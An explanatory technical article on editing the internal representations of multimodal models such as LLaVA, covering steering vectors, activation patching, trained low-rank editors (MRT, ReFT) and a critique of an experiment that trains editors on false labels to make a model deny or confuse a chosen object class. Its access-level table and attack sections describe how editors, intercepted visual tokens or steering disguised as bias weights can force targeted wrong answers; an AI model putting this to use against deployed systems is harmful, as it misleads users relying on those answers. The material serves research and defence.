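# Editing the Internal Representations of Large Multimodal Models: Steering, Attack and Defence

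## What is edited inside a multimodal model, and who can edit it

A large multimodal model (LMM) is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. It is also called a vision-language model or a multimodal large language model. People use LMMs to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and read scanned documents.

The model turns each piece of its input, called a token, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms these vectors before the model predicts a word. The vector for one token at one layer is called a representation, activation or hidden state. Representation editing changes some of these vectors while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A developer might use it to stop a model from reporting objects that aren't there, while an attacker might use it to cause such errors.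 Much of the arithmetic is the same in both cases, and most of it is short enough to do by hand.

### From an image to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA, an adapter-based model that connects an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. Suppose a user gives its successor, LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of a dog on a sofa and asks what animal is on the sofa.

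The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), which are small squares arranged in 24 rows of 24. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a piece of sofa may already contain information about the dog beside it. Anyone with access to the encoder can read or change the vectors at any of its layers. In the set-up of *Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2025), the rest of the model takes its visual input from the encoder's second-to-last layer, so a change to the last layer would have no effect.

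The encoder's vectors do not have the width that the language model uses for words. A small network, the projector, converts them. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix W:

H = W · Z

Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the visual tokens, each the same length as a word's vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead of the matrix, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that this change improves multimodal performance. One can also edit the projector's output, which is convenient because all the information the language model receives about the picture passes through it.

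The model joins the 576 visual tokens and the question's text tokens in one sequence and passes it through the language model, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The image alone therefore has 576 × 32 = 18,432 representations, any of which could be edited. Positions exchange information through attention, and in this kind of model each position can draw only on earlier ones. If the image comes before the question, a change to a visual token can affect how the model processes the question, but a change to the question leaves the image's representations unchanged.

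At the last position the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one ("dog", with luck), appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(token i | image, question, earlier answer tokens)

Each newly generated token has representations of its own, so there are more places to edit as the answer grows.

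Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen. The projector therefore had to produce visual tokens that a text-only model could already use. This gives some reason to hope that vector arithmetic developed for words will also work on visual tokens, though two vectors with the same number of dimensions need not encode information in the same way.

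How far image and text tokens come to share a space depends on the model. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) sorted representations from two LMMs into 8,192 local groups per layer and counted the mixed groups, in which neither image nor text made up 80% of the members. LLaVA-1.5-7B had none at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. Qwen3-VL feeds visual features into several of its early language-model layers, which probably explains the early mixing. This also complicates editing, because changing the visual tokens at the language model's input does not change the features added a few layers later.

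*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) calls a multimodal model "native" if it learns from images and text together from scratch and can generate both, as Chameleon and Emu3 do. These models convert an image into discrete codes, which enter the sequence much as words do. They therefore have no projector output to edit, and most of the processing happens in the shared layers. In Chameleon, image and text representations stay almost perpendicular throughout, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10 (zero means perpendicular, one means the same direction). In the LLaVA variant tested in the same paper, the figure rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Chameleon and Emu3 also pass much of what they extract from an image through a single token placed after it. Usage of "native" varies a good deal. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to Qwen3-VL, because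 that model's visual features enter deep in the network. The same paper reports that designs with a separate vision encoder still dominate among models that read images and write text.

### Replacing, adding and removing

Write h for the representation of one token at one layer, and h′ for the same representation after the edit.

The simplest edit throws h away and puts another vector in its place:

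h′ = h*

Usually h* comes from the same position and layer in a different run of the model, and the procedure is then called activation patching. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the logic in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether an internal vector holds the sum of the first two, a researcher can take that vector from a run on 4, 5 and 6, where it should stand for 9, and insert it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the vector does hold that sum, the network will return 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. With an LMM, a researcher can save a vector from a run on a photograph of a cat, insert it into the run on the dog, and check whether the answer changes. A milder version moves h only part of the way towards another vector. Kachko and colleagues use h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ, where μ is the centre of one of their local groups and α, between 0 and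 1, sets how far h moves towards it.

Adding a steering vector keeps h and shifts it:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with some concept, and the number α sets how strongly, and which way, to push. The usual recipe for v is a difference of means. Collect representations from inputs that show the concept and from inputs that do not, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

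Real representations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. If the inputs with a dog give the vectors (4, 2) and (6, 2), and the inputs without one give (1, 0) and (3, 2), the means are (5, 2) and (2, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 1). With α = 2, a new representation h = (1, 2) becomes (1, 2) + 2·(3, 1) = (7, 4). This is further out than either dog example, and an α that is too large can produce a vector unlike any the later layers received in training. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that larger multipliers made the written answers of text-only models worse, so they limited the range.

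To remove a direction, subtract whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

The dot product h · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. For h = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) it is 3 + 2 = 5, and v · v is 10, so the fraction is 0.5. Subtracting half of v from h gives (1, 2) − (1.5, 0.5) = (−0.5, 1.5). The dot product of the result with v is zero, so nothing is left along that direction. For a different token with h = (4, −2), the fraction is 1, so all of v is subtracted. The amount removed therefore depends on the token, whereas addition adds the same vector to every token.

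The mean of the examples without a dog, (2, 1), has a fraction of 0.7 along v, so removing the dog by projecting to zero leaves a vector that is unlike the dog examples and somewhat unlike the others too. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) lists projection alongside plain addition and a conditional form of addition, whose sign depends on which side of zero the representation lies.

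All of these operations came to LMMs from research on language models, but the ideas behind them are older. Word vectors allowed sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and researchers found directions in image generators that made a face smile. Geiger and colleagues used replacement, which they call an interchange intervention, to test explanations of a network rather than to control it. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used activation addition to control models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. In the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues independently shifted selected attention heads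 towards truthful answers. Zou and colleagues then named the field representation engineering and divided it into reading representations and controlling them, and Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over hundreds. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still builds its vectors this way, as a difference of means.

### Token by token

Papers that describe an edit as working "token by token" can mean either of two things.

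An editor of an LMM can choose which input positions to change: only the visual tokens, only the text tokens, or both. Kachko and colleagues use this choice to find out which kind of token a concept acts through. *Referring Multiple Regions with Large Multimodal Models via Contextual Latent Steering* (2026) considers a much narrower selection, editing only the marker tokens that refer to regions of a picture. An edit to input positions happens once, while the model processes the prompt. Its effects persist because every later token can attend to the altered positions.

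The other meaning concerns time. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the edit can be repeated at each step. Panickssery and colleagues add the same vector at every position after the user's prompt. In *Steer Where It Matters* (2026), the strength of the edit changes at every step, depending on how much the model's next-token prediction would differ without the image. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), a small classifier checks the representations, and the edit is applied only when the classifier detects a conflict between sources of information. This disturbs the model less, but the classifier has to run at every step.

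How often an edit must be applied affects who can make it. A single change to the visual tokens requires access to them only before the language model receives them. Steering the model at every generated token requires continuing control of the running model, or some way to build the steering into it.

### The hypothesis behind the arithmetic

Adding or removing a vector makes sense only if a concept corresponds to a direction, so that moving along it strengthens the concept and moving back weakens it. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. A fair amount of evidence supports it, but it has not been established.

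Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all features are. They find much more support for the weak form. Simple linear classifiers recover parts of speech, named entities and some notion of truth from a language model's representations. As evidence against the strong form, they cite work on models trained on board-game moves, where the state of the board seemed to be encoded in a highly non-linear way.

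A classifier can find information in a model's representations without proving that the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a classifier finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. To show that a direction matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's output changes.

Such experiments give mixed results. When Panickssery and colleagues added their hallucination vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, a text-only model, the average probability of the hallucinated answer on 50 test questions rose from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.42. But adding their vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Both vectors were made with the same method, so its success with one concept does not reliably predict success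 with another.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that better vectors will not entirely solve this problem. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another. A model that represents more independent concepts than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap, so steering along one also changes others. The overlaps differ from input to input, so on this account one can estimate a steering vector's general tendency but cannot predict its effect on a particular input. The experiments cover 100 concepts in text-only language models.

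In LMMs, Kachko and colleagues found that moving representations towards the centre of a local group worked better than using a difference of means in most of the conditions they tested, which suggests that one global direction is often a rough approximation. In their human evaluation, however, the improved method was only about as good as a plain written instruction to the model, which is a useful baseline for any edit.

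### Editing, fine-tuning and altered images

Fine-tuning continues a model's training and changes its weights, so every later user gets the new behaviour until someone changes the weights again. A representation edit lasts only as long as code keeps applying it. It also tends to take less compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed under five minutes on one graphics processor to compute a steering vector for a 7-billion-parameter model, against ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune it on 1,000 examples. Some methods fall in between, such as a small trained editor that computes a change for each representation while the original weights stay frozen.

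The boundary between steering a model and editing its weights is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Turner and colleagues compare their steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result, and a steering vector added at every position has the same effect, so someone could save it in the model's file as an ordinary weight. The model would then behave as if it were being steered, without any steering code.

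An attacker can change a model's representations from outside by altering the input image. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the standard form: the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input X and keeps its size below a limit ε, often so that people do not notice it. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a δ that makes the output wrong in any way. In a targeted attack, the output must match something the attacker chose. In both cases the representations change only because the model processes different pixels, so the attacker can produce only the vectors that some permitted image would produce. A direct edit can set a representation to any value, including values that no photograph would produce.

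### Four levels of access

Bartoszcze and colleagues state that interventions on representations require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal computation. This is true for someone who computes a steering vector and applies it in the usual way. The claim is incomplete for attacks, because preparing a change and applying it are separate steps that may require different access.

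| Access | What it permits | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the running model | Preparing an edit and applying it at any layer, token and step | The developer, a hosting company, anyone who runs an open model |
| Weights for preparation only | Working out a change on a private copy, then delivering it to a model that someone else runs, for example through an image or a file | Anyone who can download the weights |
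| Intermediate data in transit | Reading or altering the vectors that one machine sends to another | Someone who controls the connection |
| Inputs and outputs only | Choosing images and prompts and studying the answers | Any user of a closed service |

Auditors can also use full access to a model, and *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes steering as a tool for them. It also describes steering vectors as dependent on the model they come from, which limits how useful a private copy is to an attacker. An attack prepared on the copy carries over directly if the target runs the same open weights, but otherwise depends on the two models responding alike.

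A person who intercepts data in transit can change only the data that crosses the connection. For example, someone who intercepts visual tokens on their way to the language model can change those tokens but cannot directly edit the later layers or the generated tokens. An attacker with access only to inputs and outputs cannot directly edit any representations, and must rely on repeated queries or on material prepared against another model.

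Published research most often assumes this last situation. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume that the attacker has no inside knowledge of the model, 16 assume white-box access, 4 assume partial knowledge and 9 mix several assumptions. These labels describe what an attacker knows about the model, so they do not show whether a white-box attacker must also control the machine that runs it. The difference is large for a company that builds a product on open weights, because all its attackers can study the model but few can access its servers.

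## A small trained editor that adapts a whole model

A developer with full access to an open model can train an edit instead of computing one from averages. The developer places small functions, called editors, at chosen points inside the model and trains them on examples with known answers, while the model's own weights stay frozen. *Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (ICLR 2025) applies this method to LMMs under the name Multimodal Representation Tuning (MRT). MRT has the same aim as ordinary fine-tuning. It starts from a version of LLaVA that has learned about images only from captions, and trains it to follow instructions about them. On the paper's main benchmark, MRT comes very close to full fine-tuning with roughly one trained weight for every 3,000 in the model.

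### The editor, term by term

The editor takes a representation x, a vector with d entries, and returns

ψ(x) = x + Uᵀ(Wx + b − Ux)

U and W each have r rows and d columns, and b has r entries. The rank r is at most 8 in the paper's main experiments, while d is in the thousands for the language model. The rows of U have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Training adjusts U, W and b.

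In the formula, Ux is a list of r numbers, the coordinates of x along the rows of U. Wx + b lists the values those coordinates should take. Subtracting the first list from the second gives the distance each coordinate has to move. Uᵀ turns these r distances into a vector with d entries by multiplying each row of U by its distance and summing the results. The edit adds this vector to x.

Because the rows of U are perpendicular and have length one, UUᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Therefore

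Uψ(x) = Ux + UUᵀ(Wx + b − Ux) = Wx + b

and the coordinates land exactly on their targets. Now take any direction z perpendicular to all the rows, so that Uz = 0. Along z,

z · ψ(x) = z · x + (Uz) · (Wx + b − Ux) = z · x

so the edit changes nothing there.

For example, let x = (2, 1, 0), U = (1, 0, 0), W = 0 and b = −1. Ux is 2 and the target is −1, so the coordinate has to move by −3. Uᵀ turns this into (−3, 0, 0), which is added to x to give (−1, 1, 0). Because W is zero, the target is the same for every token, and (5, 1, 0) also becomes (−1, 1, 0). If instead W = (0, 1, 0), the target for x is 1 − 1 = 0 and the result is (0, 1, 0). The first entry now depends on the second, although the second doesn't change. An editor can use the whole representation to compute its target, but it can move the representation only along r directions.

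Removing, adding and replacing are all special cases of this formula. If W and b are zero, the editor removes whatever lies along U's rows. If W = U, then Wx and Ux cancel, and the editor adds the fixed vector Uᵀb to every token, as a steering vector would. If W is zero and b holds coordinates from another run of the model, the editor replaces the token's coordinates along U's rows with those from the other run, which is activation patching restricted to a few directions.

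In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) derived the formula from this restricted form of patching, which in the notation used here is x + Uᵀ(Us − Ux), where s is a representation from a run on a different input. They replaced Us with the trained function Wx + b, so the second run is unnecessary, and used the result to tune text-only models. They listed LLaVA as future work.

The guarantee about perpendicular directions holds only at the layer where the edit happens. Later layers mix directions and tokens, so a change along four directions can soon affect all the others.

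### Where the editors sit, and how large they are

MRT puts an editor after each of the first 23 layers of LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP-L, skipping only the unused 24th. Each editor changes every visual token, and another does the same at the projector's output. Inside the language model, Vicuna-7B, MRT edits no visual tokens, only the first few and last few text tokens, at all 32 layers. The best configuration edits the first four and last four text tokens.

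An editor has 2rd + r parameters, with r × d each for U and W and r for b. The best configuration uses rank 6 for images and rank 4 for text. If the first and last text tokens have separate editors, the parameter count is as follows.

| Place | Vector length | Rank | Editors | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 1,024 | 6 | 23 | 282,762 |
| Projector output | 4,096 | 6 | 1 | 49,158 |
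| Text tokens in the language model | 4,096 | 4 | 64 | 2,097,408 |
| Total | | | 88 | 2,429,328 |

The full model has about 7 billion parameters, so the editors' 2.4 million are about 0.034% of it, close to the 0.03% the paper reports. Sharing one editor between both ends of the text would reduce the total to 1.4 million, or 0.02%, which fits the reported figure less well. At two bytes per parameter, a complete set of editors is about 5 megabytes.

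Training and using the editors both require white-box access. During training, the error signal must pass back through the frozen layers to reach the editors. Afterwards, the editors must run inside both the vision encoder and the language model for every image and question.

A small editor can stand in for changes to billions of weights because fine-tuning also works by changing representations. At any given layer, the fine-tuned model has a vector h_FT where the original had h_base. Adding h_FT − h_base to the original vector would reproduce the fine-tuned model's state at that layer, so a small editor needs only to approximate this difference. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a simple function can often do this in text-only models. Their edits, placed after each complete layer, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average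 while training 0.04% of the parameters.

They also point out that part of each layer computes a result F(x) and adds it to the incoming vector x, so an edit made after the addition acts on the sum. Where F(x) and x overlap, the edit can't strengthen one without changing the other. Changing the weights is also limited, because it alters F(x) but not x. Training the edit and the weights together improved on training either alone by up to 3.8%.

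### Results on LLaVA

The training data came from Vision-Flan, a human-annotated collection of 191 tasks. MRT used up to 1,000 examples of each task, 191,105 in all. Training took 9 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 47 hours and 39 gigabytes for full fine-tuning. The editors learn from the labels they are given, so training them on deliberately false labels forces the model to give wrong answers.

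The main benchmark, MME, adds up scores from 14 subtasks in perception and reasoning, for a maximum of 2,800. The paper also averages accuracy over seven other tests. Three are image-classification sets, and the other four cover reading text in pictures, spatial relations, whether a picture supports a statement, and claims about objects that aren't there. A text-only model, Vicuna-13B, judged whether each answer on these seven tests matched the reference.

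The table below includes LoRA, a widely used method that adds small trained matrices to a model's weights, and MixLoRA, a variant that selects among such matrices for each input.

| Method | Parameters trained | MME | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (captions only) | – | 1110.82 | 52.46 |
| LoRA | 0.63% | 1393.67 | 61.21 |
| ReFT | 0.03% | 1473.25 | 62.90 |
| MixLoRA | 0.85% | 1509.61 | 63.30 |
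| MRT | 0.03% | 1580.40 | 64.93 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 1587.26 | 66.59 |

*Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* reports that MRT reaches 99.56% of full fine-tuning's score on MME. This is a generous measure, because the model reaches 70% of that score with no tuning. MRT recovers about 99% of full fine-tuning's improvement on MME and 88% on the seven other tests.

The ReFT row has the same scores as an ablation of MRT with editors in the language model only. The image-side editors therefore add 107 points on MME, although they have only 332,000 of the 2.4 million parameters. The vision-encoder editors alone reach 1342.46, and the projector editor alone reaches 1165.33. The gains from using the three sets of editors separately add up to well over the gain from using them all together, so their effects must partly overlap.

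MRT's headline score is also the best result from a grid search. The paper tried ranks from 2 to 8 for images and for text, then picked the combination that scored highest on MME, the benchmark it reports. Rank 8 for both gives 1505.32, slightly below MixLoRA, while rank 4 for images and rank 8 for text gives 1452.12, below ReFT. So the choice of rank can change the score by more than MRT's lead over its closest rival. Wu and colleagues had criticised the practice of tuning a method on its test set, and used separate development data.

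The seven other tests played no role in choosing the ranks, so they serve as a partial check. MRT still has the best average on them among the parameter-efficient methods, 1.25 points above M²PT, which adds trained vectors to the inputs of both the vision encoder and the language model. MRT also had the best MME score of these methods on a second LMM, MiniGPT-v2, with 1439.73 against 1421.02 for M²PT. Full fine-tuning scored 1464.88.

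Results vary across the individual tests. MRT beats full fine-tuning at reading text in pictures (40.62 to 37.26) and on two of the simpler classification sets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scores 57.20, slightly below the untuned model's 58.04. On SNLI-VE, where the model must decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open, MRT lowers the score from 34.51 to 33.34, which is about what guessing among the three options would give, while LoRA reaches 44.56.

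The paper suggests that the logic of this last task is too complex for the method, but its results suggest another possible cause. Editing the language model alone gives 39.66 on SNLI-VE, and adding the image-side editors lowers the score. Three rival methods that add trained vectors to the image side also score below the untuned model. Perhaps the image-side changes that help with recognising objects disturb something this task needs, though one test on one model is weak evidence.

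### How much to edit

The paper removed or extended parts of the edit and measured the MME score again. In the rows for text tokens, MRT edits all the visual tokens as usual.

| What MRT edits | MME |
|---|---|
| First and last few text tokens, all layers | 1580.40 |
| Last few text tokens only | 1497.35 |
| First few text tokens only | 1465.32 |
| No text tokens | about 1358 |
| All text tokens | 1233.90 |
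| Alternate layers | 1468.21 |
| Second half of the layers | 1447.41 |
| First half of the layers | 1440.32 |
| First layer only | 1329.84 |

Editing more layers helps, but editing every text token makes the model do worse than editing none. When the number of tokens edited at each end of the text varies from 2 to 10, the scores are best at 4 and 6. The paper attributes the drop to over-editing, which it suggests makes responses drift.

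This isn't a general rule about text, however. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) edited every prompt token in text-only Llama models. When the editor was trained on a general instruction dataset, most scores were within about 3 points of those from editing the generated answer as well. *PreFT* used a simpler editor, x + Bᵀ(Ax + b), without perpendicular rows, and different training settings, so we can't tell which difference matters.

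The evidence on rank is also mixed. Higher ranks did not reliably improve MRT, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports the same for ReFT in text-only models. Going from rank 1 to rank 4 there raised one average accuracy from 76.8% to 80.8% but lowered another from 84.9% to 67.0%.

None of MRT's tuning ablations varies the share of visual tokens edited. When MRT edits the image side, it edits every visual token, on the grounds that image features work as a whole and a partial edit would be ineffective. The good results with eight text tokens therefore don't show that editing a few tokens is enough to adapt an LMM.

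In *LLaVA Steering*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the share of visual tokens to edit. They had noticed that tuned LMMs pay much more attention to text than to images, and tried to correct this by editing only visual tokens, in every layer of the language model. Their editor also uses the difference between a trained target and the current coordinates. By default it changes 1% of the visual tokens, or about six out of 576.

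On the 3-billion-parameter model, the largest version of the editor averaged 57.4 over seven benchmarks, against 59.9 for LoRA and 61.5 for full fine-tuning. Depending on its rank, the editor has between 287 and 1,150 times fewer parameters than LoRA, not counting anything trained in the vision encoder or the projector. The editor has the best score of all on POPE, a test for invented objects, with 88.2 to LoRA's 87.9, but it trails by about eight points on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes.

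Editing more visual tokens mostly made results worse. On one set of questions about icons, accuracy was 84.0 with 1% of the tokens edited and 67.7 with all of them edited. But accuracy rose from 59.2 to 60.5 on VizWiz, a collection of often poor-quality photographs taken by blind people. These results conflict with MRT's reasoning about partial edits, though Bi and colleagues edit visual tokens inside the language model, while MRT edits them before they enter it. Bi and colleagues' main comparisons include no run without steering, so they don't show how much editing those few tokens contributes to performance.

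### Running time and long answers

MRT takes little compute to train but slows the model down. An evaluation that took 8 minutes on the untuned model took 12 with the editors, compared with 9 for LoRA, 21 for MixLoRA and 44 for M²PT. The gap between MRT and LoRA is probably wider in practice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a developer can merge LoRA's matrices into the model's weights before use, which removes the extra time. MRT's text editors can't be merged because they apply to only a few tokens, while weights apply to every token.

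Merging is impractical, however, when one server handles many customers, each with a separately tuned version of the model. The server then has to load different trained parameters for each request. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found that this slows down generating an answer, which happens one token at a time, much more than processing a prompt. By editing only prompt tokens, they processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as with LoRA, with 512 versions of Llama 3.1 70B on one system.

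Editing only the prompt may work less well when the answer is long. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-7B, ReFT averaged 80.2% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, against 74.7% for LoRA. On arithmetic problems, where the model writes out its steps, ReFT averaged 42.6% and LoRA 46.9%. They suspect that the edit's effect weakens as the text grows, though the arithmetic problems were also harder. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues saw a similar weakness when their prompt-only editor had to control outputs of thousands of tokens. LoRA restricted to the prompt didn't show this weakness, so the restriction alone can't explain it. MRT was tested mostly on tasks that call for a word or a short phrase, so its results are little guide to how well it would describe a picture in detail.

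### Adapting to damaged inputs without labels

MRT learns from correct answers before the model is in use. *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026) trains nearly the same editor during use, without correct answers. Its method, FIRE, is meant for inputs that differ from the training data, for instance because of bad weather or a faulty sensor. FIRE adds a Fourier transform that mixes the entries of U. W starts equal to U and b starts at zero, so the editors do nothing at first.

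Three signals replace the labels. The editors learn to bring the sound and the picture of the same clip closer together, and to keep predictions stable when part of one input is hidden. The most important signal trains them to match the mean and spread of the representations at each layer to values saved earlier from clean data.

The experiments use CAV-MAE, which classifies clips from sound and video but does not generate text, so it is not an LMM. On clips of human actions whose sound and video were both badly corrupted, FIRE raised accuracy from 31.8% without adaptation to 47.0%, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier method. Without the saved statistics, accuracy was only 36.6%, while removing the Fourier step lowered accuracy by less than a point. Editing only the first layer gave 36.9%, so here too the edit worked much better when spread over all the layers. Unlike in MRT, accuracy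 kept rising with rank, from 44.5% at rank 2 to 48.0% at rank 10.

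## Reversing an answer by editing part of the image and one word

*Re-Imagining Multimodal Instruction Tuning* also trains MRT's editors on deliberately false labels, using photographs of single objects. It aims to reverse the model's answers about one class, such as cats, while keeping its answers about every other class correct. The editors may change only the part of the image that shows the object and one word of the question.

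The paper reports that the edit reversed every targeted answer and caused no errors on the other classes. But the test may be too easy because, as the paper describes it, the edited model could pass by responding to the question alone and ignoring the picture.

### Three editors and a fixed question

The experiment uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The model is the same LLaVA as in the tuning experiments, trained on captions only. It receives each photograph with the question "Is the object an [indicator] in the image?", where the indicator is the name of a class. For a photograph of a cat, the indicator is "cat", so "Yes" counts as a correct classification and "No" as an error.

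This experiment uses only three editors, at the first layer of the vision encoder, the projector's output, and the first layer of the language model. Tuning the whole model took editors at nearly every layer. Each editor has the form described in the previous section. The paper does not give their ranks, but at the ranks that worked best for tuning, the three would have about 94,000 parameters in total.

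The two image-side editors change only the visual tokens for patches that show the object, whereas in tuning they changed every visual token. The MRT paper argues that these patches are the most closely tied to the question, but it does not explain how they were chosen. This omission matters for CIFAR-10 because the object often fills much of the frame, so "part of the image" could mean most of it. The pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so after enlargement each patch is just one or two original pixels across.

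The text editor changes only the fifth token, where the template puts the class name.

The paper sets two goals, and trains separate editors for each:

- In "misclassification", the model should deny one class. The training labels for that class become "No", and the labels for the other classes stay "Yes".
- In "misalignment", which here has nothing to do with AI alignment, the model should mistake one class for another that the experimenter has chosen. This is closer to what security researchers call a targeted attack.

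The editors go through the CIFAR-10 training set once, and the paper then measures the results on the test set.

### The reported results

The paper reports on five randomly selected classes. Before any editing, the model made errors on 18.8% of the cats, 17.3% of the dogs, 21.8% of the ships, 22.5% of the frogs and 21.4% of the trucks. With the editors running, it denied the target class 100% of the time and the other classes 0% of the time. The results for mistaking one class for another were also 100% and 0% for all five classes. If the paper used all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs per class, each 100% represents 1,000 reversed answers and each 0% represents 9,000 photographs with no errors.

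A further MRT experiment used a different question, "Is the object in the image an [indicator]?", and again produced 100% and 0% throughout, but with newly trained editors. The old text editor would have changed the wrong token, because the fifth word is now "the" and the class name is the eighth. The result shows that the training procedure works for a second template, but not that an already trained editor works on a new one.

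To handle varied wording with a single set of editors, they added a rephraser, a small language model (T5-small) fine-tuned to turn six other phrasings, such as "Do you recognize the object in the image as an [indicator]?", into the original template. Control was again 100% for each phrasing. But the rephraser converts the question before it reaches the LMM, so the editors receive only the wording they were trained on. The test therefore measures whether the rephraser can convert six phrasings that were also in its training data. With 60 million parameters, the rephraser is also several hundred times larger than the editors.

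A tougher test would use phrasings new to the rephraser. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) could serve as a template. It pairs each image with four versions of a question that differ from the original wording to varying degrees, and measures how accuracy changes between them.

The last extension moves from yes-or-no questions to Text-VQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The goal is to make the model answer "Not sure" whenever a question begins "what is the" followed by a chosen attribute. A separate set of editors is trained for each of the attributes "name", "color" and "brand", using 8,017 training examples and 1,189 validation examples. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a product's name is "gum plus", but the edited model replies "Not sure". The success rate is 100% for all three attributes.

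This time the paper reports no score for other questions. A model that answered "Not sure" to everything would also score 100%, so the score is weak evidence that the edit is selective.

### A shortcut through the question

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the question always names the photograph's class. If cats are the target, every question containing "cat" has the label "No", and every other question has the label "Yes". The word alone therefore determines the answer. An editor that pushes the model towards "No" when the question contains "cat" and towards "Yes" otherwise would score 100% on the target and make no errors on the rest, whatever the pictures showed.

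An editor of MRT's form can easily represent this rule. Suppose the vectors for three words are

cat = (1, 0, 0, 0), ship = (0, 1, 0, 0), frog = (0, 0, 1, 0)

and suppose that a positive fourth entry makes the later layers favour "Yes", while a negative one makes them favour "No". Let U = (0, 0, 0, 1), W = (−2, 0, 0, 0) and b = 1. The editor then sets the fourth entry to Wx + b, which is −2 + 1 = −1 for "cat" and 0 + 1 = 1 for the other two words. The model denies cats and affirms everything else, although no photograph has entered the calculation.

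Real word vectors overlap, but a linear function can still give ten words any ten target values if none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. This condition is easy to meet in 4,096 dimensions. It is less certain that editing one token at the first layer can always control the final answer. The paper's results show only that the three editors can do so together.

The paper does not discuss this explanation, which is inferred from the published set-up, and the editors may have learned something more interesting. Still, the errors on the other classes support it. Before the edit, the model's error rate on classes such as ships and frogs was about 20%, and after it those errors disappeared. An edit that affected only cats would have left them unchanged. A general push towards "Yes" would remove them, because "Yes" is the right answer to every question about a class other than the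 target.

If the edited model was using the images, its recognition of the other nine classes must have become flawless. That would be surprising, because in the paper's main results the fully tuned version of MRT scores 96.96% on CIFAR-10 and full fine-tuning scores 92.97%. The comparison is imperfect, since those models were trained on other tasks, while the control editors were trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

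Label errors in CIFAR-10 may also help show whether a model examines the picture or follows the word. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 275 of the 10,000 test images as possibly mislabelled, then showed each one to five people. For 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three people agreed with the official label. Suppose one of these images shows a cat but is labelled "frog". The question will then ask whether the object is a frog. A model that examines the picture should answer "No" and be marked wrong, while a model that follows the word will answer "Yes" and be marked correct.

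This clue is weaker than it looks. Most of the checkers agreed on a particular different class in only 18 of the 54 cases, and a rate of 0.18% could round down to 0%. Northcutt and colleagues also found that large image classifiers tend to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, so a trained editor might learn a few of them. A perfect score is still easier to explain if the picture didn't matter.

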